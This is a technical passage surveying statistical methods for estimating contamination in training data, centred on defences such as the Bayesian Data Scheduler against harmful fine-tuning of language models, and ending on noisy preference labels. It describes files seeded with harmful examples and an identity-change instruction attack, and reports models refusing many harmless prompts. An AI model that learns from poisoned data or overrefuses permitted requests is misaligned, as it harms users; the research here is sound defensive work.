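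Zhu and colleagues developed the method partly for radiation detectors. A detector used to find a radioactive source also records background radiation, which covers a wider range of energies than the source does. Any reading could therefore have come from the background, so irreducibility fails. But physicists can often put a lower limit on the background at certain energies, and the method uses that limit to improve the estimate.

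### What a trusted reference set contributes

In practice, a trainer knows the good distribution only through a sample of it. A trusted reference set provides that sample, and an alignment dataset can serve as one if it resembles the good examples in the new file. Blanchard, Lee and Scott turn the comparison between the reference set and the file into a classification problem, which makes it usable for data as complicated as text. The trainer builds a classifier to tell the two apart, then counts how many examples it flags in each.

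Let $a$ be the share of good examples that the classifier flags and $b$ the share of the file that it flags. Even a classifier that catches every contaminated example cannot flag more than $(1-\pi)a + \pi$ of the file. Rearranging gives

$$\pi \;\ge\; \frac{b-a}{1-a}.$$

Any classifier gives a valid bound, and a better one gives a tighter bound. In the example, flagging only category C gives $(0.2-0.1)/0.9$, or 11%. Flagging B and C gives $(0.5-0.4)/0.6$, which is the full 1/6.

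With finite samples, the trainer has to allow for error in both shares. The bound from flagging B and C falls from 16.7% to about 10% if each share could be off by two percentage points, and to zero if each could be off by five. Substantial contamination can therefore go undetected when the reference set is small, even if the file is large.

A positive bound is evidence, at a stated level of confidence, that the file contains contaminated examples. No matching test can show that a file is clean. Blanchard, Lee and Scott prove that no useful upper bound on the rate can hold for every pair of good and contaminating distributions, even under irreducibility, because the two can be arbitrarily hard to tell apart. (The proof doesn't apply with only finitely many possible observations, as in the three-category example.) Their estimator does converge to the true rate under irreducibility, but *Mixture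 Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (2016) points out that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. A guaranteed speed requires a stronger condition, roughly that a whole region of the data contains only good examples.

An upper limit therefore has to come from outside knowledge. In *PAC guarantees and effective algorithms for detecting novel categories*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues use a clean set together with a contaminated one and guarantee how many of the unwanted examples their algorithm will detect, provided the user knows an upper bound on the contamination rate. They also test nine ways of estimating the rate when the user doesn't know a bound, but without the same guarantee.

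Some analysts have no clean set at all. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) describe detectors that must tell neutrons from gamma rays, where every practical sample of one contains some of the other. They show that two such samples are enough to estimate the contamination rates if the rates add up to less than 1 and each true class is irreducible with respect to the other, meaning that it can't be written as a mixture containing the other. The same reasoning applies to two sets of training examples labelled "safe" and "unsafe" with some mistakes in both. But it assumes that the mistakes are random within each class, which is doubtful if labellers mostly err on borderline cases.

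### Estimating the rate and the scores together

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data being analysed. In a mixture model, this can mean estimating the contamination rate and using it to compute every contamination probability. If the analyst has already specified the good and contaminating distributions, expectation-maximisation only has to estimate the rate, and each round replaces the current estimate with the average of the current contamination probabilities. For the three-category file, with a contaminating distribution of (0, 0.3, 0.7) and a first guess of 0.5, the procedure gives 0.325, then 0.252, then 0.216, and eventually settles at 1/6. With a contaminating distribution of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), it settles at 1/2. Both results fit the data perfectly. The method removes the need to guess the rate, but its estimate depends on the assumed contaminating distribution.

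The statistician Bradley Efron's local false discovery rate does the calculation without specifying a contaminating distribution. It comes from experiments that run thousands of tests at once, such as comparing the activity of thousands of genes in two conditions. Most genes show no real difference, and theory predicts how their test results should be distributed. This is the good distribution in the present terminology, although in genetics the "contaminated" results are the discoveries. A histogram of all the results gives the observed density. The local false discovery rate at $x$ is the probability that a result there reflects no real difference:

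$$\mathrm{fdr}(x) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,g(x)}{f(x)} = 1 - r(x).$$

The method needs many observations because it compares counts. Suppose the trainer would expect 100 examples in category C in a clean file of 1,000, but the actual file has 200. The category alone doesn't reveal which examples are the extra ones, but the excess shows that at least half of the 200 are contaminated. The true share is higher, because a file with a contamination rate of 1/6 has only about 833 good examples, and about 83 of those would fall in C. The other 117 in C are contaminated, which gives the earlier figure of 0.58. When contamination is rare, analysts often skip this correction by setting $1-\pi$ to 1, which slightly understates $r$.

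Blanchard, Lee and Scott link their method to the multiple-testing model that Efron and colleagues used in 2001. For someone training a model, the main difference is that the good distribution has to come from a reference set or a fitted model, either of which could be wrong, whereas in genetics it may come from statistical theory.

### When the good distribution is wrong

All of these methods attribute any mismatch between the data and the assumed good distribution to contamination. Suppose the three-category file is clean but has a larger share of category C than the trainer's reference set. This could easily happen if the reference set consists of short safety dialogues and the new file consists of medical questions. The calculation would be the same, so it would still estimate that at least 1/6 of the file is contaminated and give each C example a contamination probability of at least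 0.58. Collecting more data would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

*Mixture-model likelihoods for outlier detection* (Cowley, 2022), published by the machine learning company Secondmind, gives a simple demonstration. Cowley simulated measurements of an electric motor's power at different currents and included five outliers, 0.5% of the data. The model combined a flexible curve, with normally distributed noise around it, and a very broad normal distribution for outliers. It estimated a contamination rate of 0.455%, close to the true 0.5%, and identified all five outliers.

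Cowley then changed the good data but kept the same five outliers. At each current, the new measurements had the same mean and variance as before, but most lay closer to the curve and a few lay much further above it. The learned rate rose to about 0.043, or about 43 contaminated measurements in 1,000, although there were still only five. The normal distribution could not account for the long upper tail, so the model assigned part of it to the outlier component.

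The tenfold increase comes from a company's demonstration on two synthetic datasets, so it is not typical. The mechanism is general, though, and Cowley suggests using it as a warning. If an analyst expects less than 1% contamination and the model estimates 4%, the first thing to check is the distribution assumed for the good data.

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that when the number of components is unknown and their assumed shapes are even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every fixed number goes to zero as data accumulate. Earlier work shows that the posterior settles on the true number if each component has exactly the assumed shape. The result changes when the shapes are wrong because no finite mixture of them matches the true distribution exactly. With enough data, the remaining gap becomes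 detectable, and the model adds another component to reduce it. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) had already warned of this, without a proof.

In one simulation, Cai and colleagues drew data from two normal distributions and replaced 1% of the observations with draws from a third distribution of a different shape. The estimated number of components kept growing with the size of the dataset. On measurements of gene activity in mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells, then kept rising as the sample grew towards 3,008.

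Their theorem concerns the number of components, not the contamination rate. A two-component outlier model cannot add a third component, so misfit distorts its existing parameters instead, including the contamination rate, as Cowley's example shows. Both results are reasons not to assume that a larger dataset will correct a wrong model.

### Letting the good distribution take any number of shapes

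If a single normal distribution is too rigid, the analyst can let the good data form any number of clusters. But such a model can explain an outlier as a small cluster of its own, or stretch an existing cluster to include it. *Contaminated Gibbs-type priors* (Camerlenghi, Corradin and Ongaro, 2021) addresses this by adding an explicit contaminating component. With probability $1-\pi$, an observation joins an existing cluster or starts a new one that others may join. With probability $\pi$, it comes from the contaminating component and is never grouped with others.

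The test used simulated data with two good clusters and ten outliers scattered widely around them. An observation counted as an outlier if the model's best grouping left it on its own. The table gives the average number of outliers found over 100 repetitions, where the true number is always 10. Each range covers three settings for how far out the outliers lay.

| Simulated data | Contaminating component wider than the prior for clusters | Contaminating component the same as the prior for clusters | No contaminating component |
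|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions, 100 points | 9.1–9.8 | 2.5–4.6 | 0.05–1.1 |
| 2 dimensions, 250 points | 8.4–9.7 | 6.9–10.3 | 0.02–0.06 |
| 4 dimensions, 100 points | 10.4–10.9 | 8.5–9.5 | 0.5–0.7 |
| 4 dimensions, 250 points | 13.1–14.3 | 15.6–17.4 | 0.4–0.7 |

Without a contaminating component, the model found almost no outliers. With a wide one, its average was close to the correct count of 10 in three of the four cases, but it overcounted in the fourth. The wide component had an advantage because the simulated outliers came from a wide distribution. With a narrower component, the average ranged from 2.5 to 17.4 on the same kinds of data, so the count depended heavily on an assumption about width that a user would have to make in advance. A correct count also doesn't guarantee that the model identified the right ten points.

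A separate simulation used categories instead of measurements, such as the species recorded in a wildlife survey. When 10% of 10,000 observations were contaminated, the average estimates of the number contaminated were between 1,004 and 1,021, close to the true 1,000. When none were contaminated, the average estimates were still between 20 and 182, depending on the other settings. Like contaminated observations, rare but legitimate categories can appear only once, and the model classified some of them as contamination. A dataset may therefore be clean even if such a model estimates that 1% of it is contaminated.

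Camerlenghi and colleagues also analysed 131,204 records of North American frogs, in which 296 of the 619 species appeared only once. They suggest that misreported names may explain some of these single records. Under the model, about 226 of the 296 are due to contamination, so a typical single record has a contamination probability of about 0.76. This estimate does not identify which names are wrong.

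For 139 stars near a distant star cluster, the model could use position, velocity and chemical composition to tell individual stars apart. It singled out 16, including seven of the nine that astronomers had previously classified as contaminants. Of the other nine it singled out, the astronomers had classified five as likely cluster members and four as members.

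## Weighting fine-tuning data by inferred safety

Most of the mixture models above need a description of the contaminating distribution, and their estimates depend heavily on that description. A trainer screening fine-tuning data has no obvious way to provide one, because harmful text can take almost any form. A weighted likelihood avoids this problem because it models only the good distribution and lets the analyst infer how much each observation should count.

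### Raising a likelihood to a power

A weighted likelihood raises each observation's density to its own power:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i \mid \theta)^{w_i}.$$

A weight of 0.5 makes an observation count half as much as one with a weight of 1. Taking logarithms turns the powers into multipliers, giving the weighted log-likelihood $\sum_i w_i \log g(x_i \mid \theta)$. A language model's loss on an example is the negative log probability of the answer, so maximising a weighted likelihood is the same as minimising the weighted training loss from the first section.

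A mixture model considers two explanations of each observation and computes the probability of one of them. A weighted likelihood has only one explanation, and the weight $w_i$ only sets the size of the penalty for a bad fit. Because the weighted likelihood has no hidden indicator $z_i$, $w_i$ is not the probability of any event.

Maximizing the likelihood alone would push every weight to zero, and the model would ignore the whole dataset. The slope of the log likelihood with respect to $w_i$ is $\log g(x_i \mid \theta)$, which is negative whenever $g$ is below 1, as a language model's probabilities always are. Student's $t$ distribution avoided this problem because each observation had a proper normal density with variance $\sigma^2/w_i$. That density includes a factor of $\sqrt{w_i}$, which favors a larger weight when the observation fits. A bare power of $g$ has no such factor, so every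 method in this section has to add something that keeps the weights from falling to zero.

### Reweighted probabilistic models

Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2017) turned the weighted likelihood into a general recipe: take any model whose likelihood is a product over observations, raise each term to an unknown weight, put a prior on the weights, and infer the weights along with everything else. They studied three priors:

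- Independent Beta distributions keep every weight between 0 and 1, so no observation counts for more than it did originally.
- A scaled Dirichlet distribution makes the weights add up to $n$, so lowering one weight raises others.
- Independent Gamma distributions let any weight rise or fall freely. Wang and colleagues use this prior for theory and advise against it in practice.

The Gamma prior gives a simple formula for the most probable weight. If its parameters are $a$ and $b$, and $\theta$ is known,

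$$\hat w_i = \frac{a-1}{b - \log g(x_i \mid \theta)}.$$

In the earlier standard normal example, $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ give weights of 0.52, 0.16 and 0.07 to observations at 0, 3 and 5. With $a = 101$ and $b = 100$, the weights are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.88. The order is the same, but the weights depend on both the fit and the strength of the prior. Wang and colleagues prove that, under all three priors, an observation's influence on the estimate falls to zero as its likelihood does.

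In one simulation, three quarters of network waiting times followed a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts) with mean 5, and the other quarter came from failures with mean 50. Fitting a single Poisson distribution to all the data gave an estimated mean of about 18. The reweighted version of the same model gave about 5 and put the failures' weights near zero, even though it included no description of the failures.

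Data can also get low weights because they come from a minority that a one-group model cannot describe. Wang and colleagues simulated a study of colour blindness in which family history mattered much more for men than for women, but they gave the model no information about sex. The reweighted model recovered the correct slope for men, even when 40% of the people were women, by giving the women less weight. The weights fell into two clusters, and Wang and colleagues suggest treating this pattern as a warning that the model lacks a group.

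The same thing happened with a million real ratings from 6,000 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation service. When Wang and colleagues replaced some users' films with random ones, those users' weights fell, and fell further as the share of random films rose. But the model also gave low weights to a few genuine users in the original data, film enthusiasts who watched many genres. Giving them less weight improved predictions for other users, although nothing was wrong with their records.

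### Bayesian Data Point Selection

In a reweighted model, the bulk of the data determines what counts as normal, which is a problem for a file that may be mostly harmful. *A Bayesian Approach to Data Point Selection* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a small trusted dataset to set that standard instead. Earlier methods searched for the data weights that would make a trained model perform best on such a set. That search takes a lot of computation because every change to the weights also changes the trained model.

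Xu and colleagues treat the weights and the model's parameters as unknowns in one Bayesian model. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on uncurated example $i$ and $m_j(\theta)$ the loss on trusted example $j$. The uncurated data and their weights define a prior on the parameters, proportional to $p(\theta)\exp(-\sum_i w_i \ell_i(\theta))$, and the trusted data have likelihood $\exp(-\sum_j m_j(\theta))$. Langevin sampling then updates the parameters and the weights together. Once the model predicts the trusted data well, the method gives more weight to uncurated examples on which the model also has a low loss, an effect Xu and colleagues call loss alignment.

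In their early experiments, most weights drifted to zero, as the argument above predicts. They therefore chose a prior on the total:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\sum_i w_i - \beta n)^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

With $\beta = 0.05$ and 1,000 examples, the weights should add up to about 50, and $\tau$ sets how strictly the prior enforces that total. The prior doesn't favour any particular example.

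The method worked well on image labels. Xu and colleagues gave wrong labels to 80% of 40,000 training images and kept 10,000 clean images as the trusted set. Their classifier was 20 percentage points more accurate than ones trained without data selection. When they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on a mixture of public instruction datasets, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.6 to 2.4 points on four benchmarks.

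When half the labels were wrong and the prior was loose ($\tau = 0.5$), the method gave higher weights to the wrongly labelled images than to the clean ones. It separated them correctly only with a very tight prior. A user without some labels known to be wrong would have no direct way to notice the reversal.

Xu and colleagues kept the random noise in the Langevin updates at about 0.00001, far below what sampling theory prescribes for their step size. With so little noise, the procedure effectively searches for one good setting, and they use the last values it reaches. The weights in their experiments are therefore point estimates, even though the model defines a full posterior.

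### The Bayesian Data Scheduler

Hu and colleagues adapted this approach to defend against harmful fine-tuning in the Bayesian Data Scheduler (NeurIPS 2025). It is meant for providers that train models on customers' files and have an alignment dataset. It doesn't require a collection of harmful examples, which several rival defences need in order to simulate attacks in advance.

In its graphical model, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, the fine-tuning and alignment datasets are observed, while the language model's parameters and a weight for each fine-tuning example are unknown. The language model depends on the fine-tuning examples and their weights, and it generates the safe answers in the alignment dataset. The alignment dataset has no direct link to the weights, so it provides evidence about an example only through the language model.

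Bayes' rule gives the joint posterior over parameters and weights:

$$p(\theta, w \mid D_{\text{ft}}, D_{\text{safe}}) \;\propto\; p(D_{\text{safe}} \mid \theta)\;\frac{p(D_{\text{ft}} \mid \theta, w)}{p(D_{\text{ft}} \mid w)}\;p(\theta, w).$$

The first factor is higher for models that predict the safe answers. The numerator is the weighted likelihood of the customer's file, $\exp(-\sum_i w_i \ell_i(\theta))$. The denominator measures how well models in general fit the file under those weights, which prevents weights from looking plausible just because they make the file easy to fit. The last factor is the prior.

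Averaging over the language model's parameters shows what the weights mean in this posterior:

$$p(w \mid D_{\text{ft}}, D_{\text{safe}}) \;\propto\; p(w)\; p(D_{\text{safe}} \mid w, D_{\text{ft}}).$$

A set of weights is more plausible the better a model trained with it predicts the safe answers in the alignment dataset. An example that doesn't affect those predictions, such as a labelled film review, should keep its prior weight. In the exact model, a weight therefore measures an example's effect on how well the trained model predicts the alignment dataset.

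### Two updates and a missing term

The scheduler stores a raw score $v_i$ for each example and converts the scores into data weights $w_i$. It alternates between two Langevin updates with step size $\alpha$ and random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_\theta\Big[\log p(\theta) - \sum_j m_j(\theta) - \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\Big] + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon,$$

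$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_v\Big[\log p(v) - \sum_i w_i\big(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\hat\theta)\big)\Big] + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first update trains the language model on the alignment dataset and the weighted file together. The second adjusts the weight of each example in the file by comparing the current model $\theta$, which learns from both datasets, with a safety-agnostic model $\hat\theta$, which fits only the weighted file. An example loses weight if the current model predicts it much worse than the safety-agnostic model does. In practice, both updates use small random batches instead of the full sums. After the last step, the provider delivers the current model to the customer.

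Comparing the two models' losses can separate harmful examples from difficult ones. Suppose a hard mathematical proof has a loss of 2.0 under both models, while a harmful answer has a loss of 2.0 under the current model and 0.2 under the safety-agnostic one. The gaps are 0 and 1.8, so only the harmful answer gets less weight.

However, the scheduler never trains the safety-agnostic model. Hu and colleagues assume that its loss is about zero on every example, because it fits the file so well. The proof and the harmful answer then both have a gap of 2.0, so the update treats them alike. The assumption is least accurate for examples with low weights, since they have little influence on a model trained on the weighted file. In the exact update, the gap would narrow as such an example lost weight, so its weight would fall more slowly. The approximate update keeps pushing the weight down for as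 long as the current model's loss stays high.

Xu and colleagues' weight update omits the same term, which comes from the normalising constant of their data-based prior. After the approximation, the two methods use the same loss signal and differ mainly in how they keep the weights from collapsing.

### Why the weights are relative

The scheduler converts raw scores into weights with the softmax function:

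$$w_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_k e^{v_k}}.$$

The weights always add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. Leaving out the prior, the step size and the noise, the change in a raw score is

$$-\,w_i\Big(\ell_i(\theta) - \sum_k w_k\,\ell_k(\theta)\Big).$$

An example's weight rises if its loss is below the weighted average and falls if its loss is above. With three equally weighted examples whose losses are 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0, the average is 1.0, so the first two scores rise by 1/6 and the third falls by 1/3.

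Hu and colleagues also tried the sigmoid function, which converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Starting from scores of zero, the same three losses lower the scores by 1/8, 1/8 and 1/2. Scores fall faster for harmful examples, but they fall for every example. Using the scores themselves as weights has the same effect. For that version, Hu and colleagues prove that errors early in a run affect the final weights more than later errors do, which is a concern because the model has learned little about safety early in the run.

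| Method | What determines which data fit | What keeps the weights from collapsing |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The bulk of the dataset | A prior that favours weights near 1, or a fixed total of $n$ |
| Xu and colleagues | A trusted set for the task | A prior on the total, about $\beta n$ |
| Hu and colleagues | An alignment dataset | A softmax, which fixes the total at 1 |

### A network that scores new data

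When the scheduler stores one score per example, the number of scores grows with the file, and a new example has no score until the provider trains again. Hu and colleagues therefore built a second version in which a small language model with 125 million parameters reads each example and scores it. The scheduler infers the parameters of this network instead of the individual scores. Statisticians call this amortised inference because the computation used to train the network is spread over every example it later scores.

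On the task in the original training file, the neural version did almost as well as the individual scores, with 1.7% harmful answers compared with 1.2%. Hu and colleagues then used the trained network to weight new files without further training. The rate of harmful answers was 2.5% for new examples of the same task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and 2.8% when news articles replaced the film reviews. Some of what the network had learned about harmful examples therefore carried over to a different kind of harmless data.

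### Experiments with harmful files

In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on files of 1,000 examples. Each file mixed sentiment examples with harmful ones from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The alignment dataset held another 1,000 examples from an enriched version of BeaverTails. After training, they gave the model 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts and used a moderation model to judge the answers. The harmful score is the percentage of answers judged harmful.

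The best rival was Booster, which trains the model in advance to resist simulated attacks. Averaged over harmful shares of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20%, its harmful score was 10.94, compared with 1.34 for the scheduler. Ordinary fine-tuning, after an initial round of safety training, averaged 33.58. The gap widened as the harmful share grew:

| Harmful share of the file | Ordinary fine-tuning | Booster | Scheduler |
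|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 25.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | – | 77.2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | – | 75.9 | 1.5 |
| 100% | – | 76.6 | 1.8 |

This protection did not lower accuracy on the sentiment task, which averaged 93.8% for the scheduler and 93.0% for Booster at harmful shares up to 20%. Results were similar for news classification, school mathematics and general instructions, with harmful scores between 1.1 and 2.3 at a 10% harmful share. Two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B, had harmful scores of 1.3 and 0.9.

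The alignment data, harmful examples and test prompts in these experiments all derive from BeaverTails, which could make the task easier than a real attack. Hu and colleagues partly address this by taking the harmful examples from two other datasets, RealToxicityPrompts and AdvBench. The scheduler's harmful scores were between 0.8 and 1.9, while Booster's were between 18 and 28. The scheduler's scores also stayed below 2 when an attacker added an instruction to every example for the model to adopt a new identity.

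Larger files did not weaken the defence. With 10,000 examples, 30% of them harmful, the score was 1.3, compared with 77.2 for Booster. The scheduler stores only one extra number per example, so it adds little time or memory. Training took 0.64 hours and 25.4 GB of memory, compared with 0.61 hours and 25.3 GB for plain fine-tuning. The method also needed little trusted data, since 100 alignment examples were enough for a score of 1.7.

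A low harmful score can also come from a model that refuses too much. Hu and colleagues checked for this with XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, and used GPT-4 to classify the answers. The model fully refused 21.2% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 2.4%. For example, it refused a question about poisoning a character in a video game. It fully refused 89% of the unsafe prompts and complied with 11%, although GPT-4 counted as compliance at least one reasonable answer that rejected a racist premise. Hu and colleagues attribute the refusals of safe prompts to the base model's limited understanding of language. The test cannot show whether that is right without results for the same model trained another way. An alignment dataset made up entirely of harmful requests and safe answers could also teach a model to refuse too readily.

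### How much the weights contribute

Hu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method on the sentiment task:

| Version | Harmful share | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10% | 1.2 | 93.7% |
| No alignment dataset | 10% | 77.9 | 94.3% |
| Sigmoid instead of softmax | 10% | 16.7 | 92.2% |
| Raw scores used as weights | 10% | 16.5 | 0.0% |
| Full method | 30% | 1.2 | 93.3% |
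| No weights | 30% | 11.2 | 93.7% |

Without the alignment dataset, the harmful score rose to 77.9. Hu and colleagues explain that the model no longer learned what was safe, so harmful examples stopped having high losses and the weights became wrong. But the scheduler has no separate round of safety training, so the model also learns to give safe answers from this dataset. Removing it therefore affects both the weights and the model's safety training, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the higher score.

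A more informative comparison is with the version without weights, which trains on the two datasets together and treats every example equally. At a 30% harmful share, its harmful score was 11.2, while Booster's was 40.6. Mixing in the alignment data therefore accounts for about three quarters of the scheduler's advantage over Booster in this setting. The weights account for the remaining 10 points, which still matter because they reduce harmful answers from about one in nine to about one in eighty.

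Even this figure may overstate the benefit of weighting some examples more than others. In the published formulas, the softmax weights add up to 1, while 1,000 unweighted examples have a total weight of 1,000. Removing the weights may therefore also have changed the balance between the customer's file and the alignment dataset. A control with equal weights and the same total would separate the two effects.

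The results for the other weight functions only partly match the theory. If all the weights fall towards zero, the model should learn little from the file and remain safe. The version that used raw scores as weights learned nothing useful. Its accuracy was 0%, the same as Llama2-7B's on this task before fine-tuning, but it still gave harmful answers 16.5% of the time. The sigmoid version learned the task almost as well as the full method and was about as harmful as the raw-score version. A general fall in the weights doesn't explain either harmful score. Raw scores have no lower limit, so some weights may have turned negative, which would train the model away from those examples, but sigmoid weights can't be negative.

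### Whether the weights are a posterior on safety

Hu and colleagues describe the method as learning a posterior distribution of each example's "safety attribute". Their plots support the weaker claim that the weights ranked examples well in these files. At harmful shares from 20% to 90%, most harmless examples received higher weights and almost all harmful ones received lower weights. Treating the weights as posterior beliefs about safety raises several problems.

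The clearest limitation is that softmax weights compare examples only within one file. Suppose every example in a file is harmful, and three of them start with equal weights and have losses of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. The first example gains weight, despite being harmful, because its loss is below the average of 2.5. The total weight is the same for this file as for a clean one. A high weight therefore shows a provider that an example fits better than others in the file, but the provider cannot tell from the weights that the whole file is bad. Similarly, some examples in a clean file must have below-average weights.

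The scheduler nevertheless scored 1.8 on a wholly harmful file. Separating good examples from bad ones cannot explain this score, because the file contained no good ones. For this case, Hu and colleagues used 5,000 alignment examples instead of 1,000 to make the defence more stable. The score is probably due to the alignment data outweighing the file.

The individual scores also pose a mathematical problem. Hu and colleagues start all of them at 0.1 and use a flat prior, which favours no value over any other (the section on prior sensitivity below covers their tests of other priors and starting values). Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so neither the data nor the prior limits how large the scores can be. The posterior therefore has an infinite total and is not a proper probability distribution. The convergence theorem that Hu and colleagues cite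 for Langevin sampling assumes that the posterior falls off in every direction, so it doesn't cover this version. If the losses stayed fixed and there were no noise, the updates would keep moving weight towards the example with the lowest loss. How far they get depends on the step size and when training stops.

The neural version has a normal prior on the network's parameters, which avoids the infinite total. But any given network gives each example a single weight with no spread. Uncertainty could come only from comparing many sampled networks, and the procedure ends with one. The individual scores also come from the last step of a single run, whereas the contamination probability in an outlier model is an average over many draws. A weight near the middle of the range could mean that the evidence is mixed or that training stopped before the score had moved far.

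### High loss and difficulty

The approximation that removes the safety-agnostic model leaves loss as the only evidence about an example. Deng, Cui and Zhu (2023), in *Towards Accelerated Model Training via Bayesian Data Selection*, point out that examples are often hard because of a wrong label, real ambiguity or an unusual pattern. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, the meaning of a high loss depended heavily on the data. Always training on the highest-loss images gave 90% accuracy when the labels were clean, slightly better than the 87% from random selection. With 10% of the labels wrong, this method reached only 28% because it kept choosing mislabeled images.

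Deng and colleagues instead compare two predictions. Their ideal score is the log probability of a label under a model that learned from both trusted and training data, minus its log probability under a model that learned from the training data alone. A merely difficult image has a low probability under both models, so its difficulty largely cancels out. In practice, they use a large pretrained model in place of the trusted data. With 10% wrong labels, their method reached 91%. Hu and colleagues' exact update has a similar two-model form, but their approximation does not cancel out difficulty in this way.

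The sentiment task may not show the harm done by discarding difficult examples. Its correct answers are single labels that a model learns quickly, while a harmful answer contradicts what the alignment dataset teaches for similar requests. The harmless examples therefore have low losses because they are both safe and simple. School mathematics and general instructions are harder tests. The scheduler's harmful scores there were slightly higher but still low, at 2.0 and 2.3, and its accuracy on both tasks was also higher than every rival's. So it did not discard enough difficult examples to hurt the average result, though averages would not reveal the loss of a few rare and valuable ones, like the film enthusiasts in MovieLens.

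### Soft weights or a filter

Hu and colleagues prefer partial weights to deletion because partial weights reduce the effect of misjudging an example. They add that a provider who doesn't know what share of the data is harmful has no good way to choose a filter's threshold.

Hu and colleagues compared the scheduler with two filters on data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. One filter used a language model to judge whether each example was harmful, and the other checked for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity. The harmful scores were 35.2 and 27.6 with the filters, respectively, and 1.2 with the scheduler. Accuracy was also lower with the filters, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the filters deleting harmless examples.

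This is weak evidence for soft weights themselves. The language-model filter scored slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning without a filter, which scored 33.7, so it must have been a poor detector or a poor match for this task. At a 30% harmful share, the two filters scored 40.5 and 29.6, while mixing in the alignment data without weights or detection scored 11.2. Most of the difference between the scheduler and the filters could therefore come from joint training. A better test would delete the examples that the scheduler gives low weights and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

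Similarity to the alignment dataset is a bad guide to which examples are safe. DSIR, which resamples the customer's file to resemble a reference set (here the alignment dataset), had a harmful score of 56.1, worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues note that DSIR relies on the file and the reference set having similar distributions. The alignment dataset consists of harmful requests with safe answers, so the examples in the file that resemble it most are probably the harmful ones. For a file about film reviews, an alignment dataset is a poor sample of the good distribution, and the methods in the previous section that need such a sample could not use it directly. The scheduler works because it trains the model on the alignment dataset and then uses the loss.

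### Later methods and an independent test

*SLDR* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tests the scheduler as a baseline and uses a different moderation model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, as judge. In its main comparison, the scheduler had an average harmful score of 1.68 and an accuracy of 91.8%, close to the original results. In the other comparisons, most of the scheduler's harmful scores were between 1 and 4, but one was 8.6. A different research group using a different judge therefore also found a low average, but did not replicate the near-constant score of about 1.

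*Antibody* (2026) instead bases the weights on a comparison between the probability of an example's answer and the probability of a refusal to the same prompt. A harmless answer should be far more likely than a refusal, even if it is difficult, so this comparison may distinguish harm from difficulty better than loss alone. *Antibody* also identifies a feedback loop in which harmful examples gain weight as the model begins to learn from them, because their answers become more probable. To counter this, it prepares the model before fine-tuning by simulating the drift with harmful examples, so it relies on the simulated attacks that Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

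*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, the method that discards low-weight examples, uses a safe reference set and a harmful one. It chooses weights that move the customer's data closer to the safe set and further from the harmful one, using optimal transport to measure how much one dataset must change to match another. The harmful set plays much the same role as the contaminating distribution in a mixture model. It lets the method compare the data directly with harmful examples, but someone must first specify what counts as harmful.

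A single set of weights based on overall similarity may also be too crude. *Two to Tango* (2026) compared a variant of this push-pull weighting with its own method, which selects the safety examples most relevant to what the model is currently learning. The weighting made models safer but did not perform as well as the task-specific method. The experiment did not include Hu and colleagues' scheduler, which also uses one alignment dataset for every task.

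## Reversed preference labels and unreliable annotators

Unlike harmful text, a preference label has only two possible values, so if the recorded label is wrong, the correct one is its opposite. A trainer can therefore write down the contaminating distribution exactly and return to the simplest form of the mixture model.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong rarely measure errors directly. Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that 20–40% of the pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, cite reports of more than 25% inconsistent feedback in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic. Inconsistency rates differ from error rates. If two annotators each make random mistakes on 15% of pairs, they disagree on about 25% of all pairs, but two careful annotators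 could disagree just as often if many of the answers were about equally good.

### From Dawid and Skene to Crowd-BT

Dawid and Skene (1979) studied observers who classify the same items when the true categories are unknown. Their method uses expectation-maximisation to alternate between estimating each observer's error rates and re-estimating the categories, giving more weight to the more accurate observers. It estimates error rates by comparing observers with one another, so it needs several judgements on the same items.

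Preference labels compare two answers, so a model of them also needs the probability that one answer beats the other. The formula in the first section, $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$, is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. In 2013, Chen and colleagues combined it with annotator reliabilities in Crowd-BT, a method for ranking items from crowdsourced comparisons. Annotator $k$ reports the true preference with probability $\eta_k$, the annotator's reliability, and the opposite preference otherwise:

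$$P(k \text{ reports } A \succ B) = \eta_k\,\sigma(s_A - s_B) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_B - s_A).$$

This is the mixture likelihood with a separate contamination rate, $1-\eta_k$, for each annotator. An annotator with reliability $\eta_k = 0.5$ is no more accurate than a coin toss, and one below 0.5 is wrong more often than right.

### How RE-PO scores a label

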